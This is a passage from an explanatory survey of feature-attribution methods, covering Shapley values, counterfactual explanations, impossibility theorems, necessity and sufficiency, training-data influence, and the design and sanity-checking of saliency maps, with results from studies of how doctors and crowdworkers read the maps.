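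Suppose a model takes two coin flips, A and B, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The average output is ½, so when the coins differ, there is ½ to share between them. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict the output, so the Shapley calculation credits whichever coin comes second. Each comes second half the time and gets ¼. If the dataset records B twice, as B and C, A gets the credit unless it comes first of the three. Its share rises to ⅓, while B and C get 1/12 each. The predictions haven't changed, but the second coin's total share has fallen from ¼ to ⅙. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could disagree for this reason.

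### What would change the decision?

A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected loan applicant what change would have led to approval, such as an extra $5,000 of income. *Counterfactual Explanations vs. Attribution Based Explanations*, a post for Fiddler by Shanbhag and Taly, compares this approach with attribution.

Their example is a lender that requires a credit score above 650 and an income above $20,000. An applicant who meets neither condition has to fix both. When this applicant is compared with one who meets both conditions, each feature gets a Shapley value of −½. The values would be the same if the lender accepted anyone who met at least one condition, but then fixing either would be enough. The attributions are correct in both cases, but the applicant needs different advice.

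The two kinds of explanation can also pick out different features. If most successful applicants have no capital gains, an applicant with none gets little or no attribution for that feature, yet reporting some gains might be enough for approval. Past missed payments may have a large attribution, but the applicant can't undo them.

Counterfactual explanations have problems too. They usually describe the smallest change that would alter the model's decision, so someone has to decide how a $1,000 rise in income compares with ten points of credit score. For some common models, such as large collections of decision trees, finding any such change can be computationally very hard. The advice may also fail in practice, because a person who raises their income by changing jobs also resets their job tenure, which may make the model's decision less favorable. Shanbhag and Taly consider attributions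 and counterfactual explanations complementary, and Fiddler offered both.

### An impossibility theorem

People nevertheless use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In one study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, the researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on overall survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this as an inference that is unsafe in general.

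Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model responds when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its present value. For example, the output might rise with the feature or fall with it. The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature varies continuously around its present value, and the baseline gives some weight to values beyond the chosen distance.
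- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that fit either description nearby and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, no rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee a better result than random guessing. Specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity, where each is the worst-case rate of correct answers over all models that fit one of the descriptions. A coin toss reaches this limit, scoring ½ on both.

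Suppose two models each have one feature, and both output 0 when the feature is 0 (the baseline) and 1 when it is 1 (the input). Completeness fixes the feature's attribution at 1 in both models. The first model's output rises steadily from the baseline and keeps rising past the input. The second's climbs to 1.5 halfway, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. A small increase in the feature from its input value would raise the first output and lower the second, but the attribution is the same because it depends only on the total change from the baseline.

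The theorem covers guarantees for a whole class of models, so it leaves open whether attributions are informative about the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used attributions to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

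The image results are less worrying than they sound, because the questions were about single pixels, and hardly anyone needs to know what brightening one pixel would do. The tabular results matter more because one of the datasets was about credit approval, where people do ask whether changing a single entry would help.

Narrower questions are still answerable. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, and in a linear model all the usual methods work. For larger changes, the user can simply run the model many times. If the model's slope never exceeds L, then n random trials within distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

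1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never give a false alarm. With a slope of at most 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% effect on the output, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, though, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. Taly's team did something similar, without the guarantee, when they deleted words from questions and ran the model again.

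### Necessary and sufficient features

Taly had already worked on an alternative to single-feature scores. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), Watson, Gultchin, Taly and colleagues measure how far a group of features is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Within a set of comparison inputs, a condition's sufficiency is the share of inputs meeting it that have the outcome, and its necessity is the share of inputs with the outcome that meet the condition.

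These measures separate models that attributions cannot. Take x₁·x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ from the table above, and let the comparison inputs be the four combinations of 0 and 1, all equally likely. For an output of 1, the condition x₁ = 1 has these scores:

| Model | Sufficiency of x₁ = 1 | Necessity of x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ (needs both) | ½ | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂ (needs either) | 1 | ⅔ |

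Watson and colleagues' algorithm, LENS, searches for the smallest conditions whose sufficiency meets a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 1, it would return "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1" for the first model, and "x₁ = 1" and "x₂ = 1" as separate conditions for the second. They also show that a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to a random group of other features makes that group more sufficient. Because the value is an average, it doesn't show which groups were sufficient by themselves.

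Necessity can be defined in more than one way. In an example from Watson and colleagues' slides, 15 of 100 applicants get a loan, and 5 of those 15 have a degree, so the necessity of a degree for approval is ⅓. But 40 of the 50 applicants without a degree are refused, so defining necessity by what happens without the degree would put it at 80%.

The slides report that LENS gave more informative explanations than SHAP for the same number of features. However, it takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible feature groups doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20. It also couldn't make the even-pixel model clearer, because nothing less than the whole image determines that model's answer. People can't avoid the computation by reading necessity and sufficiency off ordinary attributions. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports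 that many common methods failed to identify necessary and sufficient features reliably.

### Training examples

The attribution showed that the model treated "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer, but not where the model had learned to do so. Researchers can look for the source with training-data influence methods, which score each training example for its effect on a prediction. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) adapted one such method, TracIn, to language models.

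TracIn uses copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, it compares the gradient of the error on a training example with the gradient of the error on the prediction of interest. If the two point in the same direction, a training step that reduces the first error also tends to reduce the second, and the example counts as helpful. The full gradients cover every weight in the network, so people often use only those for the last layer to save computation.

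Yeh and colleagues found that using the last layer works badly, because different examples share much of their processing there. Many examples get large scores of opposite sign that mostly cancel out, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. In a small news classifier, the average similarity between the gradients of two examples was 0.23 in the last layer and 0.035 in the first. They therefore used the first layer, which holds the word embeddings. This also let them split each influence score by word, so a developer could see which words in a training question accounted for its influence.

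Yeh and colleagues checked the scores by removing the most influential examples, retraining the model and measuring how much the prediction changed. This is a more direct test than most attribution methods get, because it measures what happens without the examples. On three language classification tasks, their version did 4 to 10 times better than existing methods. However, these results are for classifiers, and they note that their finding about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) also disputes which layer is best.

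### Inside the network

Because of implementation invariance, input attributions by design don't reflect how a network computes its output. For example, one network might determine whether an image has an even number of black pixels by counting them, while another might flip a switch at each black pixel. If the two networks' outputs always matched, their attributions would be identical too.

Researchers can study the mechanism by attributing a prediction to a network's internal components instead. *Interpreting AI Systems Through Features, Data, and Model Components* (Zhang, 2025) treats this as a third "why" question, alongside those about input features and training data. Sarti makes the same division in a February 2026 lecture, *Attribution, Tracing Influence to Inputs and Model Components*. In one of Sarti's examples, a language model continues "ladies and" with "gentlemen". Removing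 "ladies" makes "gentlemen" much less likely, so the word matters. Attribution to components could also show which parts of the network carry that information to the output. In the even-pixel networks, it might lead a researcher to the counter or the switch.

But a high score for a component doesn't show what the component computes. The researcher still has to find out what makes it active, and needs some idea of what a counter would look like to recognise one, as with the retinal images. Attributions also still don't show how components interact. If x₁ and x₂ in the earlier table are neurons instead of input features, each still gets an attribution of ½ whether the next layer needs both of them or either one.

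Removing a word or a neuron also requires choosing a baseline. Sarti says there is no good replacement for a deleted word. GPT-type models are not trained with a blank word, and averaging over a hundred random replacements for every word takes a lot of computation. Switching off a neuron likewise means choosing another activity level for it, and an unusual choice can push the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The output may then change because of that state, even if the neuron had little to do with the original prediction.

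## How can a picture of attributions mislead?

A program can print the attribution next to each word of a sentence or each field of a loan application. A photograph may have a million pixels, so people look at an attribution map instead, and someone has to decide how bright to make each pixel based on its attribution. These brightness choices can change what a viewer concludes even when the attributions are correct.

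Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, studied these choices. Taly was one of the five authors. They give three reasons why a person may find a map hard to understand:

- The model reasons differently from the person.
- The attribution method distorts what the model does.
- The picture distorts the attributions.

These three problems call for different responses. If the model reasons differently from a person, the map is working properly, and the patch that looks wrong may be its most useful part. If the attribution method is at fault, the developer needs a different method or baseline. Drawing the attributions better helps only with the third problem, the one the paper addresses.

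### Most of the attribution is too dim to see

The obvious way to draw a map is to give the largest attribution full brightness, usually 255, and scale the rest in proportion. The team did this for a photograph of a fireboat, using Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and showing only the positive attributions. The map highlighted the water jets on the left but not those on the right or the boat's structure, so a developer might have concluded that the network ignored those parts.

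Most of the attribution was too dim to see. A map of just the 500 pixels with the largest attributions looked much the same, but those pixels held only 7.7% of the total magnitude (the sum of the attributions, ignoring their signs). The rest lay in a long tail of pixels with small attributions. Across 63 test images, about 150,000 pixels out of a million had to be visible to show 80% of the magnitude. Two attribution methods besides Integrated Gradients had similarly long tails.

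The team's remedy is to clip the largest values. In the fireboat image, they ranked the pixels with positive attributions from largest to smallest and found the pixel at which the running total reached 75% of the total. The largest attribution was about 25 times this pixel's, so if the largest gets a brightness of 255, this pixel gets about 10, which looks black. They then lowered every value above the 99th percentile to that percentile, which cut the ratio from 25 to 5 and raised the pixel's brightness to about 50, which people can see.

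Clipping makes the top 1% of pixels equally bright. Since the ratio fell by a factor of five, the cut-off must be a fifth of the largest attribution. Two pixels in the clipped map can therefore look the same even though one has five times the attribution of the other.

### Four principles that conflict

Clipping helps a picture meet one principle of good visualization but makes it worse on another. Sundararajan and colleagues propose four such principles. Coverage is their own, and the other three are standard in visualization or computer vision. The last column gives the main drawback of each fix.

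| Principle | Requirement | Fix | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical integrity | Brightness matches the size of the attribution, and colour shows its sign | A linear scale, with green for positive and red for negative | Most of the attribution is too dim to see |
| Coverage | A large share of the important features is visible | Clip the largest values | The brightest pixels all look alike |
| Morphological clarity | Features have a clear shape, without visual noise | Fill small holes and remove stray dots | A fine texture that the model relies on may disappear |
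| Layer separation | The viewer can see both the attributions and the original image | Draw outlines around the important regions | Differences within a region disappear |

Even a linear scale achieves graphical integrity only roughly, because people don't perceive brightness linearly.

To draw the outlines, a program sets every remaining non-zero attribution to 1 and groups connected pixels into regions. It keeps the regions with the largest total attribution and draws only their borders, so the doctor can see the lesion without green shading over it. But keeping only the top few regions reduces coverage again, and someone has to choose how many to keep.

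Negative attributions can also clutter the picture. In the fireboat image, the red dots marking them always appeared next to positive attributions, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. These dots add little. But sometimes a whole feature counts against the predicted label, and a viewer would want to know that. The team recommends showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative ones only if they prove mostly redundant.

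People may start to ignore a cluttered attribution map, but a designer who keeps adjusting it until it highlights what experts expect will encourage confirmation bias. The model will then seem to rely on the same evidence as the experts, and they will miss the cases where it doesn't.

One of the paper's retinal maps comes from a photograph that the network correctly graded as showing severe diabetic retinopathy. The clipped map highlighted many of the lesions, but also a notch in the image, which is not a sign of disease. The team suggests that the network had learned to use the notch as a clue because some makes of camera may have photographed more patients with certain grades of disease, but they report no test of this. A designer who removed the notch from the map as clutter would have removed the only visible hint of a possible spurious feature.

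### Which maps did doctors prefer?

The team then asked five ophthalmologists to compare different pictures of the same attributions. Two of the five assessed each image. Each doctor first graded the original photograph, then saw two maps side by side and chose the one that better supported their evaluation. They could also give reasons, such as one map missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

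The first comparison, on 87 images, was between the naive map (the plain linear scale) and a clipped one. For these images, the team clipped at the 95th percentile and set everything below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the naive map by about 2 to 1. In the second comparison, on 51 images, they preferred outlines to the clipped map, again by about 2 to 1.

The first result went against the paper's own example, the photograph with the notch. In that case, the naive map missed many small lesions, and both ophthalmologists who assessed it preferred the clipped map. Naive maps did miss important features more often overall, which accounted for most of the cases where a doctor chose the clipped map. But clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant features, and the doctors did not find these helpful once the essential features were visible.

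Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their clipping was probably too aggressive. Clipping at the 95th percentile gives full brightness to 5% of the pixels, or 50,000 in an image of a million, compared with 10,000 at the 99th. The doctors never saw a milder version, so the result is evidence against these settings more than against clipping in general. The team suggests a slider so that users can adjust coverage.

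Outlines did well, although they missed features more often than the clipped maps did. Of the 36 judgements that went against the outlines, 31 cited a missed feature. The doctors never compared outlines with naive maps, so the study doesn't show which they would choose. The error bars are too narrow because they were calculated as if every judgement were independent, even though all of them came from the same five people.

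A bigger problem is that the study measured doctors' preferences, not their diagnostic accuracy. The team says they would ideally have measured how accurately doctors graded with each kind of map, as Google's reader study did for one kind. They used preference because there was no independent record of what a correct map looks like. To limit confirmation bias, they chose a task in which doctors can readily recognise all the relevant signs of disease.

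The drawback of that choice is that a doctor who already knows every sign will call anything else "irrelevant", including a notch that the network does use. So some complaints about the clipped maps may really have been about the network, and a naive map could have won votes by hiding the network's faults.

### Would a random network give the same map?

The paper also warns against ignoring the sign of an attribution, because maps from two very different networks can then look alike. The warning arose from a dispute the year before.

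In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer down to the first. This destroys what the network has learned, so its explanations should change too. They measured the change with rank correlation, which is 1 when two attribution maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. They reported that maps from random networks were similar to the originals, both to the eye and by this measure. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation dropped at first but then stayed steady through much of the randomisation.

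They suspected that the maps mostly reflected low-level structure in the image, which a convolutional network (then the standard design for images) picks up even with random weights. If so, the maps would look much the same whatever the network had learned, and would be of little use for debugging.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, the paper, replied that the similarity came largely from how it compared the maps. The comparison had ignored the signs of the attributions. It had also included pixels that match the black baseline, which get zero attribution from any network. A made-up image with four pixels shows the effect of both choices:

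| Pixel value | Average gradient, trained network | Attribution | Average gradient, random network | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The two sets of gradients have little in common. But without their signs, they rank the pixels in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. Both maps would show two black pixels, one dim pixel and one white pixel. With the signs included, the correlation is −0.33, because the white pixel counts against the label in one of the networks.

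Sundararajan and Taly found the same thing in a network that reads handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and shared zeros alone raise the rank correlation. Two otherwise random sets of positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 even when only half their entries are shared zeros. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized, and it fell to zero when they kept the signs of the attributions.

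The remaining 0.4 comes from multiplying the average gradients by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the same for both networks. Brighter pixels therefore tend to get larger attributions whatever the weights are. Multiplying digit images by random numbers gave an average correlation of 0.424, about where the real comparison settled.

Their other objection concerned scaling. As the weights became random, the score for the original label dropped, and by completeness the attributions added up to less and less. A program that stretches every map to full brightness hides this decline, so a map from a network with almost no evidence for a label can look as vivid as one from a network that is nearly certain.

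The reply acknowledged that "we do not show that local explanation methods are trustworthy". It covered only Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, and it agreed that maps needed more careful design, the subject of the 2019 paper.

### The response in "Sanity Checks"

The critics extended their work in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They now reported correlations both with and without signs, and the results agreed with Sundararajan and Taly's. When signs were kept, the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

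However, a viewer could still see a bird in the maps after the team randomised several blocks of the network. The cause is the same multiplication that produced the 0.4. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied photographs by random numbers instead of gradients, the results still looked like the photographs.

In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The Integrated Gradients maps changed, particularly in sign, but the digit was still clearly visible. The team thought an analyst might well mistake such a map for a legitimate one. Colour doesn't entirely solve this, because an analyst usually has only one map and doesn't know which strokes should be green.

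They argued in a footnote that a picture usually can't show what the attributions add up to, so losing this total through scaling shouldn't affect how people perceive the picture. The pixels alone can't show the total, but a designer can print it beside the map. The 2019 paper recommends a similar label, with the class and the prediction score. Neither side tested whether viewers would take notice of such a label.

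Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer, passed the tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a network.

### Which points survived?

Later experiments support both sides' main findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was random and stayed there. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that Gradient × Input, a simpler method that also multiplies by the pixel values, showed the bird whichever layer was random. So the signed attributions depend on what the network has learned, but the shapes in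 the map are poor evidence of what it has learned.

The verdicts on individual methods have held up less well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a digit image contains nothing except the digit. Correct maps for a random network that responds to the digit and a trained one that classifies it could therefore look alike. So they built tasks where the right answer depended on only part of the image. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it passed the check. This suggests that its earlier failure came at least partly from the choice of task.

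In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) credit Sundararajan and Taly's point about signs and add two objections to using the test to rank methods. One is that a completely uninformative method that produces maps of random dots gets an excellent score, because each map differs from the next.

Their second objection is that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no weights higher up can make the output depend on it, so the grass should be dark in the maps made before and after randomisation. Guided Backpropagation did worse than Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test, but clearly beat it in a test that covered parts of the image in order of attribution and measured how far the prediction fell.

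Binder and colleagues don't dispute the principle that an explanation should depend on the model. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version averages each map over noisy copies of the image before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Another checks whether the map becomes more disordered when the whole network is random. On the second, none of the ten attribution methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

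Researchers still use the original test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It remains useful for catching a method that ignores the model. But a method whose attributions depend on the weights can pass the test and still explain the prediction poorly.

### How people read the maps

The randomisation tests compare maps with each other, mostly by formula, so they can't show what a person would conclude from the maps. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge from heat maps whether an image classifier's predictions were correct. The participants were right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was 73%.

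The participants' answers hardly depended on whether the classifier was right. They gave one answer (presumably "correct") for about 70% of the images where it was true and 67% of those where it was false. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that the maps caused the overconfidence. The maps also came from three other attribution methods, not Integrated Gradients, and most of the participants were not experts, whereas the 2019 paper assumes a viewer who can do the model's task.

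The study was mainly about colour. Switching between three colour schemes made no significant difference to accuracy. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, were about as accurate as the others but less confident, and they found the task harder. A scheme designed for colour-blind people did not close these gaps. The 2019 paper has maps in green and red, which people with the most common kinds of colour blindness confuse.

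Studies still ask people to judge attribution maps. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. They also picked the map that was easiest to understand from sets of three. As with the ophthalmologists, a high rating shows that people found a map persuasive, and a clear map of a wrong prediction could persuade them too.
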